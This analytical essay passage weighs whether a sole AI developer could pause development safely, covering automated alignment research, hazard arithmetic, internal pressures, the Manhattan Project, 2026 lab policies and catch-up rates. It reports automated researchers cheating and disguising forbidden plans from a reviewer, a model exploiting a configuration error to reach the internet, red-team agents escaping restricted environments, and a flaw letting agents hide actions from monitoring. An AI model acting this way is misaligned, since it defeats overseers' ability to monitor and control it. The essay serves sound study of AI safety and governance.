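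For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each researcher proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also built from Claude Opus 4.8, then checked the code. If the monitor approved it, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score and tried again.

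The score measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean over three to five tests, which favors methods that make similar progress on every test. With two tests, a method that closed 64% of one gap and 4% of the other would score 16%, rather than the 34% an ordinary average would give. A method scored zero if there was any test on which it made no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, forbade copying from stronger models, and kept one test for each failure hidden from the researchers.

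The top-scoring method beat the original model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The selected methods also did better in almost all of the longer audits, in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the model's audit score to 65% using only about 2,400 training examples. The released version scored seven points higher.

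Twenty-eight human researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, and the automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues do not consider the comparison fair, because the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so was partly due to luck. The cost difference is easier to interpret. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers were paid $150.

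Chen and colleagues detected cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. The figure includes only the cheating that the monitors caught, and the automated researchers were not trying very hard to hide it. A system that wanted to corrupt the research would presumably be harder to catch.

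The results mostly concern problems that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* had warned about research where human judges cannot tell good work from bad. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a test could grade, and they acknowledge that their findings may not extend to research that is harder to judge. They also did not check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

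The automated researchers also tended to stay close to the existing literature. Of their methods for reducing excessive agreement with users, 98% trained the model on its own corrected answers, building on a published technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method did much better in the audits for one failure and worse for another. Research that stays close to known ideas is useful if the developer needs to apply them more thoroughly, but aligning superhuman AI may need a new idea.

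Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could improve more slowly than capability research, because the hardest failures take longer to observe. Researchers can't run a test hundreds of times in a weekend if each run requires a model to work for several days. A developer that has stopped scaling is better placed because its capability isn't advancing while it runs these slow experiments, but it still needs them to succeed eventually.

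### How much a month of waiting is worth

An equation in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) helps to show how fast the developer would have to learn. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats the danger of catastrophe as a hazard, which is the chance per month that it happens now if it has not happened already:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × rate of capability gain] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the capability of the developer's most advanced system, and *h*(*F*) is the state hazard of having a system that capable. The function *k*(*F*) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the rate of gain gives the step hazard per month. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. They halve each time *S* rises by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

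During a pause, capability does not increase, so only the state hazard remains, and it shrinks if researchers are learning. What they learn continues to protect the developer after it resumes development. The overall risk depends on the hazard added up over time. If this cumulative hazard is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

Suppose the state hazard is 1% a month, and the developer will face a cumulative hazard of 1.0 when it builds more capable systems. If it does not pause, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

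Now suppose it pauses for 12 months and knowledge grows by 0.086 a month, the rate in Gan's scenario. By the end of the pause, *S* has risen by 12 × 0.086 = 1.032, and the later hazard has fallen from 1.0 to e^(−1.032), or about 0.356. The pause itself adds 0.01 × (1 − e^(−1.032))/0.086, or about 0.075, because the monthly hazard starts at 1% and falls as researchers learn. If they learn nothing, the pause adds 0.12 and the later hazard stays at 1.0.

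| | Hazard during the pause | Hazard afterwards | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 63% |
| 12-month pause that produces knowledge | 0.075 | 0.356 | 0.431 | 35% |
| 12-month pause that produces none | 0.120 | 1.000 | 1.120 | 67% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values. The example also assumes that the developer resumes at the pace it would otherwise have kept. But it shows that the same twelve-month wait can cut the risk almost in half or raise it slightly, depending on how much researchers learn. If they learned half as fast, at 0.043 a month, the probability would be about 50%.

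In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) derives that a pause helps only if the monthly growth in knowledge, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds the state hazard of standing still. In the paper's example, the hazard ahead is 1.0 and the state hazard is 0.01, so knowledge must grow by more than 0.01 a month. New knowledge lowers both hazards in the same proportion, so this threshold does not change as the wait continues. If researchers made the easy discoveries first, as Carlsmith expects, and progress then fell below 0.01 a month, waiting longer would increase the risk.

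A rate of 0.086 is well above that threshold, but Gan derived it from a judgement by the AI Futures Project rather than from observations of research. The project judged that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and that strict safety regulation could cut this to about 40%. Gan treats the regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how fast knowledge would have to grow during it to produce that improvement. Because the calculation assumes that waiting reduces the risk, the resulting rate cannot be evidence that waiting works.

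Gan's scenario also limits how much faster a rich developer could learn. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows only with the square root of the share of computing power that safety research receives. If the developer raised that share twentyfold, from 5% to 100%, it would learn about 2.7 times as fast. These returns are assumptions too, but they illustrate how a developer could devote all its computing power to safety and still learn slowly.

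The equation can also represent the dispute over frontier models. As Gan notes, Amodei argues that stronger models have already made safety research much more productive. If that continues, *S* will grow faster at higher levels of *F*, which is a reason to pause later. Knowledge from weak models might also become less useful as capability rises.

Gan tests both possibilities over 18 months of full-speed development, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. If knowledge keeps its value, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the knowledge is also lost, the best time moves to about the ninth month. A pause at that point leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing at the start and 75% for not pausing. On these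 assumptions, a developer that stopped early would lose little by studying weaker models. But Gan assumes that research on those models is productive to begin with, which critics of a pause doubt.

A late pause also leaves the developer with a system that is already dangerous. In Gan's scenario, the hazard just before the end of the period is 1.20 a month, half of which is state hazard. A developer that stopped there would still face the state hazard of 0.60, which means about a 45% chance of catastrophe in the first month. Plan A stops at about the same level, but it gets there more slowly and relies on guards that the equation leaves out. Those guards and the knowledge gained on the way would have to make the state hazard sixty times smaller to reach the worked example's 1% a month.

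The case for waiting therefore requires that researchers keep learning while capability stays at the ceiling, and that they learn fast enough to outweigh the danger of keeping the existing systems. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Chen and colleagues measured how much a model's scores on known failures improved, but nobody knows how to use those scores to estimate the reduction in the chance of catastrophe from a superhuman system.

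## Whether a developer without rivals would keep its resolve

Gan's arithmetic assumes that a developer that decides to pause for twelve months will do so. Waiting until alignment is understood might take decades, and for much of that time the developer would be able to build the system it has decided not to build. Even without competitors, its own staff, owners or leaders might push it to go ahead.

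### Pressures from within

A developer that waits gives up the income that more capable systems would bring, and it still has to pay for its staff and chips. Having no rivals may increase the temptation to stop waiting, since a monopolist can charge more for a new product than a company with competitors can.

The prospect of curing diseases could persuade people who care little about money to resume development. Carlsmith puts deaths worldwide at about 60 million a year. Someone who believes superintelligence could prevent nearly all of them will count almost five million lives lost for every month of waiting. Conscientious leaders would probably feel this pressure most, and anyone who wanted to resume for less admirable reasons could use the same argument.

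Many of the staff will want to build rather than wait. People tend to become AI researchers because they enjoy making things that nobody has made before, and waiting means leaving the most interesting experiment undone. Some will also have careers that depend on new results.

People at the developer will also disagree about the danger, and the evidence may not settle the matter for years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey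 zone" and expects Anthropic to spend a long time in it. People at a waiting developer who wanted to resume could truthfully say that nobody had shown the next system to be dangerous.

A developer without rivals in AI could still be owned or controlled by a state with military enemies. That state's armed forces may want the most capable system they can get.

A new leader might also end the pause. Carlsmith lists new political leadership among the reasons governments would struggle to keep up restraint for decades, and a company or joint project would have the same difficulty. If each new leader had a 90% chance of keeping the pause, it would have only a 53% chance of lasting through six successive leaders.

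The developer might also abandon its ceiling without deciding to. Suppose a team asks to train a model with 5% more computing power than the largest so far. The new model will hardly differ from one the staff already know, so the request looks harmless and the developer grants it. The next team asks for 5% more than that. If the developer grants one such exception a month, after four years it will be using more than ten times the computing power it started with. Autonomy can grow in the same way. The developer might let a model run unsupervised for a weekend for an urgent experiment, and later for a week.

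### When a good plan stops looking good

Some of these pressures would affect even a developer that foresaw them. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one when it is made but no longer looks best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

In Carlsmith's example, waiting was worth 0.9 to a developer without rivals, and going ahead was worth 0.5. Suppose its leaders give anything years away only half the weight of what they can have at once. When they make the plan, the dangerous system is still years away, so they halve both values and resolve to wait, because 0.45 for waiting is more than 0.25 for going ahead. Once they can train the system, going ahead would pay off immediately and is worth the full 0.5, while the reward for waiting is still years away and worth 0.45. They now prefer to go ahead, although the risks are exactly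 what they expected. With these payoffs, the reversal happens whenever they give the future a weight below 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

A developer that knows its resolve may weaken might want to make resuming development difficult in advance. Odysseus did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths.

But people also change their plans for good reasons. Karnofsky helped devise responsible scaling policies in 2023, and by 2026 he was arguing against rigid commitments in them. He thinks it is harder than he had expected for companies to write rules that will still make sense years later, and that a bad rule can stop them from doing what is best for safety. He wants it to be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without making every change hard.

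Karnofsky's disagreement with those who favour binding commitments can be put as a comparison of two losses. Suppose the developer binds itself and later wants to resume. With probability *q* its reasons are good, and the commitment causes a loss of *G* through needless delay. With probability 1 − *q* they are bad, and the commitment prevents a loss of *L*. Binding is worthwhile if (1 − *q*)*L* is greater than *qG*. If resuming by mistake is ten times as bad as waiting too long, the developer should bind itself unless *q* is above 10/11, or about 91%. For a superintelligence that might kill everyone, *L* is presumably far more than ten times *G*, which favours binding. Karnofsky was writing about companies with competitors, where a needless pause could also let less careful companies take the lead, so *G* was much larger for them than it would be for a sole developer.

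### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, and they never turned their research into a large industrial programme. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, ordered an intelligence mission called Alsos to find out how far they had got. In 1944, as Houghton recounts in a dissertation on scientific intelligence, the Americans discovered that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war. The project continued without a German rival and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. American aircraft dropped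 two bombs on Japan in August.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, did leave, and he explained why forty years later in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). He had joined so that Hitler would not be the only one with a bomb. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, he asked to go, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a history page from the US Department of Energy, describes him as the only scientist to leave wartime Los Alamos for moral reasons. He had other reasons too. He was lonely in America and did not know what was happening to his family in Poland, according to *The Non-Neutral Scientist of Neutrons* in the Polish magazine Przekrój.

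Rotblat thought most of the scientists who stayed had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Among those who did have scruples, the reason he heard most often was curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and meant to join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Others put the matter off until the war with Japan was over, because they thought a quick end would save American lives. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. This account relies on Rotblat's memories of conversations, and he was hardly neutral. Still, those who planned to object later waited until the bomb already existed.

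Rotblat's departure had little chance of influencing them. Security officers had compiled a thick file of allegations that he was spying for the Soviets. He refuted them, but the officers still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone, and he had to say that he was worried about his wife. Colleagues who shared his doubts would not have learned that he had acted on them.

The project carried on after Germany's failure removed its original reason, but it had two other reasons to finish. The United States was still at war with Japan, and Groves at least was already looking ahead to the Soviet Union. The physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat at Los Alamos that he foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a developer with no rivals at all would behave.

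The Manhattan Project differs in two other ways from a developer that has resolved to wait. It had never made such a resolution, and the people who built the bomb did not think it might act against them. A developer that fears its own system has a selfish reason not to build it.

The case is better evidence about particular pressures. Some scientists who thought the project should stop kept working out of curiosity or worry about their careers, and neither motive depended on Japan or the Soviet Union. Groves's remark suggests that the military had its own purpose for the bomb well before the original purpose lapsed. A developer whose competitors vanished might find new reasons to build just as easily.

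### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

AI companies have at least promised to wait. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic set out the safety measures it would need at each level of capability. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models get ahead of those measures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

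Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always let the company relax its restrictions in some circumstances. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how those circumstances widened. At first Anthropic could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, it could do so if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

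Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause. It explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

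That reason does not apply to a developer without rivals. Although Anthropic no longer promises to pause in a race, it kept a version of the pledge for when it is well ahead, a situation close to having no rivals. An appendix covers the case where Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic's working test for such a model is whether it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under those conditions, Anthropic would require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would delay development and deployment until it had that argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead. The promise is untested, and Anthropic would decide for itself whether the conditions held.

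Karnofsky's second reason for the change has less to do with competition. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it could have been forced to stop, which would have greatly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. But a sole developer would also lose money and prestige by pausing, so its assessors would have a similar motive to find that the danger was still some way off.

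People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky says that the company had always been free to revise the policy, but accepts that it was responsible for giving the impression that the commitment was binding. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Well before version 3.0, a commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the LessWrong post that announced the original policy, had called Anthropic's presentation of it misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause. A developer can evidently believe that it has bound itself, or let others believe it, while keeping the power to release itself. Anthropic issued three further versions by 26 May 2026.

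OpenAI, which also had rivals, did pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for the company's latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring, and admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

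The second pause began around 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days. It had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for that month. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

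OpenAI itself judged that the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the announcement.

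These pauses show that a developer can stop for a few weeks even in a race, so a developer without rivals could presumably do the same more easily. They are weaker evidence about whether it could wait for years. In both pauses, OpenAI had specific faults to repair and could expect to finish soon. It also wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest run, but in September its chief scientist, Pachocki, still held that no lab had sufficiently solved the problem. OpenAI was waiting for better safeguards, whereas a developer waiting to understand alignment has no such list of repairs.

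Neither company's history shows how a sole developer would behave, because both had competitors throughout. Anthropic may have dropped its pledge mostly because of competition, in which case a developer without rivals would have kept it. Or competition may have given Anthropic an acceptable reason to drop a pledge that had become too burdensome anyway. Karnofsky's account gives some support to each explanation.

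### How one developer could bind itself

The most obvious remedy is a law that forbids the developer to pass its ceiling without permission. Carlsmith would make it illegal for a company to proceed with a dangerous system unless a neutral third party certified that it met clear safety standards, based on a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Such a law would mainly counter the pressure of revenue and changes of leadership. Investors who wanted the company to proceed without certification would have to press its chief executive to break the law, and a successor would be bound by the same rule. Anthropic's Board can change its policy after consulting the trust that helps to oversee the company, while a legislature usually takes longer to change a law and has to debate it in public. An earlier post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*,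 argued that voluntary action by companies is not enough if the risk is large.

A law does much less to restrain a state owner's military interest, because the government that wants the system can usually amend the law or exempt itself. Laws can also go out of date in the way that worries Karnofsky, so legislators would do better to specify who must give permission and what they must be shown than to list particular safeguards.

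Outside auditors with a veto would help when people inside the developer disagree about the danger, or when its assessors are under pressure to reassure. Anthropic already provides for outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and who publish their comments on its risk assessment. It commits to this review only when the assessment covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information. Even then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will in the meantime "effectively be grading its own homework". With a veto, METR and Redwood could have kept OpenAI's training paused until they had checked the repairs.

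A veto would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to go ahead. Auditors would still be in Karnofsky's grey zone like everyone else, because a veto would not give them better evidence. Their independence would also be harder to protect if there were only one frontier developer, since it would be their only possible client for audits of frontier systems. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers who depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Somebody other than the developer would have to pay for the audits and guarantee access.

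A developer would counter its staff's enthusiasm and career interests by separating the people who build models from those who approve them. The approvers should gain nothing from a new model, in pay or reputation. Anthropic only partly separates these roles, because its chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, is one of the two people who approve its risk reports. The Board and the trust must approve a report only if the company's case rests heavily on the argument that other developers' systems pose similar risks anyway. A developer without rivals could not use that argument, so the same rules would never require its Board to approve a report. Williams and Freund suggest requiring the Board's consent before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

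Separation works better if staff can object safely. Anthropic lets them report breaches anonymously, gives them at least one person to contact who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also commits not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Under such rules, Rotblat could have told his colleagues why he was leaving. The rules would not have removed the career fears he described, because a scientist who stops a project may still not be hired for the next one.

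In August, OpenAI adopted a default rule for its monitoring that covers what to do when nobody is sure. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A waiting developer could apply the same principle to its ceiling, so that the pause continues unless named people lift it.

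Requiring unanimous agreement to resume development helps when people disagree about the danger. Suppose five people have a say, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to resume. The chance that development restarts by mistake is 67% if any one of them can restart it, but about 0.03% if all five must agree. In practice they would read the same reports and make some of the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller. Unanimity also makes it harder to resume once it is safe. If each of the five has an independent 80% chance of recognising this, all of them will agree only 33% of the time.

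A default can also stop small exceptions from accumulating. The developer would measure every request against the original ceiling instead of the last exception, and each exception would expire unless the approvers renewed it. After the first 5% increase, the next three would need approval as breaches of 10%, 16% and 22%, and by the fifteenth the team would have to ask openly for twice the permitted computing power. New leaders would also have to decide openly to end the pause, instead of letting it lapse.

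None of these rules would hold back a determined state owner, which could change the law and replace the approvers. A developer could still slow its owner down by giving up the means to go ahead, for instance by keeping too few chips to train anything far above the ceiling, which would lengthen the breakout time. If passing the ceiling required three years of building chips and data centres, officials who demanded a more capable system during a crisis would have time to reconsider, and so would their successors. Having fewer chips would also slow the developer's alignment research and leave it poorly placed to respond if somebody else passed the ceiling first.

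## How capability reaches others during the wait

A developer that limits how capable its AI becomes also needs everyone else to stay below that limit. Critics of the argument doubt that others will, because gains in capability leak to other developers. If the critics are right, a developer without rivals today will have rivals before it understands alignment.

Capability can leak by several routes, and a pause closes only some of them.

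### Which leaks a pause stops

Theft is the fastest way for capability to reach others. Training a system sets billions of numbers, known as its weights, and anyone who copies them can run the system without having to train it, given enough chips. A pause does nothing to prevent theft, and a developer that keeps a dangerous system for ten years has to guard it the whole time. If the developer instead refuses to train systems above the ceiling, a thief can steal only systems at or below it and would have to do their own research to go further.

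Outsiders can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, using 3% of the computing power. If frontier models allowed a similar saving, somebody with a thirtieth of the computing power otherwise needed could come close to the developer's level almost at once. A developer can prevent this by refusing external deployment, because outsiders need the model's answers to train on. If it stops scaling but keeps selling access to its best model, outsiders can still distil that model.

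Methods spread through publication. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A points out that Google's researchers published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their success. A paused developer cannot take back what it has published, but once it stops capability research it has little new to publish. The exception is alignment research, which has to continue and may turn up ways to make systems more capable.

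Staff who leave take unpublished methods with them, and these can be very valuable. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), one developer may need up to 61 times as much computing power as another to reach the same capability, because of methods particular to each company. A pause may even speed up this leak, because researchers who want to build will look for somewhere they still can. The developer could keep paying them to do other work. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent from 1994, the International Science and Technology Center, which kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

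The remaining routes don't involve the developer. Outside researchers find better methods, chips get cheaper, and people may hide chips from whoever is supposed to count them. One developer's pause doesn't stop any of this, though an agreement covering everyone who has chips could to some extent.

### How soon an outsider could catch up

Suppose an outsider has a fraction *f* of the computing power it would need today to match the paused developer. It knows the current methods and never gets any more chips. If better methods divide the requirement by *a* each year, then after *t* years the requirement has fallen to 1/*a*^*t* of what it is now. The outsider catches up when 1/*a*^*t* equals *f*, so the catch-up time is

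*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*a*).

Researchers disagree widely about *a*. The usual reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that treats better methods as if they made each model and its training data larger every year. Scher and colleagues take from it their figure of a threefold annual fall in the computing power needed. The figure covers only 2012 to 2023, and only the first and largest stage of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, of roughly three to four times a year, though one is a guess by Amodei.

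*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a higher estimate. The researchers combined scores on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then separated the effect of better methods from the effect of more computing power. They estimated the effect of computing power alone from three families of Meta's Llama models, in which capability rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. Better methods were adding about 0.297 units a year at the frontier, which is equivalent to multiplying computing power by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This factor varies widely between the families, with the first two implying five and four and the third implying twenty. The full range runs from 1 to 50.

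The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each level of capability, it fits a trend line to the models that reached that level with record-low computing power. On the median line, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels matter gives a factor of 60. For the following year, the author expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

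Epoch AI's article reviews estimates of both kinds and finds none of them very reliable. Lines like MIRI's are often based on a handful of models, and some have produced absurd results, such as a factor of 30,000 a year. Statistical models like the 2024 paper's assume that every company's methods are equally good at any given time, which is false and might make the estimated growth as much as nine times too fast. The article's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

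| Source of the rate | Annual factor *a* | Catch-up time with 10% of the computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, highest figure | 60 | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Every figure in the table would be bad news for a developer that expects to wait for decades. The uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. Under MIRI's interval alone, an outsider with 10% of the computing power could catch up in anywhere from five months to more than three years. At the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range, where *a* is 1, the outsider never catches up.

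Cheaper hardware shortens these times further. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Moore's law (the long-running improvement in computer chips) multiplies the computing power that a fixed budget buys by about 32 over ten years, or by about 1.4 each year. With methods improving threefold a year, this hardware gain cuts the catch-up time at 10% from 2.1 years to 1.6.

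The formula's target is the developer's ceiling, which outsiders can reach without causing a disaster. If the developer stopped well below the point where danger begins, an outsider who catches up has built something the developer considered safe enough to keep. The danger comes when the outsider continues past that level. A low ceiling is therefore easier for outsiders to reach, but leaves them further from anything dangerous when they do.

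### Better methods need chips too

All this takes *a* as given, but researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, an older LessWrong post, argues that most of the clever ideas of recent years would never have appeared if the price of computing power had stayed the same, because people would not have run the trial and error that produced them.

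Many improvements also do little to help somebody with few chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares modern training methods with those of the early 2010s. The usual estimate for the largest models is a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over a decade. For tiny models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the gain may be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, an outsider with 10% of the necessary computing power would need almost eight years for efficiency gains to make up the shortfall. Most of the gain at large scale came from the move to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow.

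Epoch AI's article cautions that the experiments behind this evidence stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations, so the result for large models extends the trend by a factor of 100,000. The evidence is also less relevant to a state with a hidden data centre than to an amateur with a few chips, because the state can train at a scale where the improvements do help.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds a similar split between the frontier and the levels below it. Developers advanced the frontier mainly by using more computing power, nearly 5,000 times as much over the period studied, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. Yet the computing power needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Others can therefore match a system from a few years ago with very little computing power, but still need a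 great deal to surpass the best existing one. This favours a developer that stops at the frontier, at least until its systems are a few years old.

The Plan A team's forecasting model can be used to estimate how much progress would slow if nobody could add chips. One milestone in the model is the automated coder, an AI that can take over the engineering work of machine learning. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, it arrives in 2030 without restrictions. If the computing power for experiments and training stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, so the remaining work takes about four times as long. The period between the automated coder and superintelligence grows from 16 months to well over five years.

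The delay comes partly from the lack of larger training runs and partly from slower improvement in methods. A rough calculation for the same run suggests that methods would improve at about half their usual speed, averaged over the first twelve years. An outsider who gained from methods at half speed would take twice as long to catch up, or 4.2 years instead of the 2.1 in the table.

The result depends heavily on when the freeze begins. If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, because a freeze leaves existing chips running and there are many more of them by 2029. The run also came from an unreleased version of the model. The model's assumption that research becomes about 2.5 times as productive with ten times the computing power for experiments is based on interviews and surveys.

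A sole developer cannot count on this slowdown just because it has paused its own capability research. It can leave its chips idle or use them only for safety research, but it does not control what others buy. To slow outsiders' research, it would need governments to limit the supply of chips, or need to own most of them already.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

Outsiders do not only invent methods. They copy the leader, and a leader that stops gives them less and less to copy. Gan works out what this means for a follower that advances both ways. Let *G* be the gap in capability. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount *r* by its own research and a fixed share *δ* of the remaining gap by copying. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at *r* + *δG* a month, and the follower catches up after

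*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*₀/*r*),

where *G*₀ is the gap at the moment the leader halts.

Suppose a follower is six months behind, copying closes the remaining gap at a rate of 13% a month, and the follower's own research closes another 3.4% of the original gap each month. The leader can then halt for twelve months before the follower catches up. At its initial speed of about a sixth of the gap a month, the follower would catch up in six, but copying brings in less as the gap shrinks, and the follower depends increasingly on its own slow research. It closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the remaining 31% in the next six.

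Gan's twelve-month figure is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements of the lead and the catch-up time, not on observations of real developers. Gan calculated how much the follower must be copying for the two judgements to be consistent. In the full version of the model, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If real followers copy less than that, the leader gets less extra time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could do more of its own research and would need only 4.4 months to catch up.

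Once the follower catches up with the leader, it has nobody left to copy. In Gan's scenario, its own research then runs at about 13% of the speed the leader could manage at the same capability and date, so a leader that noticed it had been caught would have some time to decide what to do. The leader could also have stayed ahead throughout by using a little under 1% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. But it would then no longer be waiting, because it would be moving gradually past its ceiling and facing a step hazard each time.

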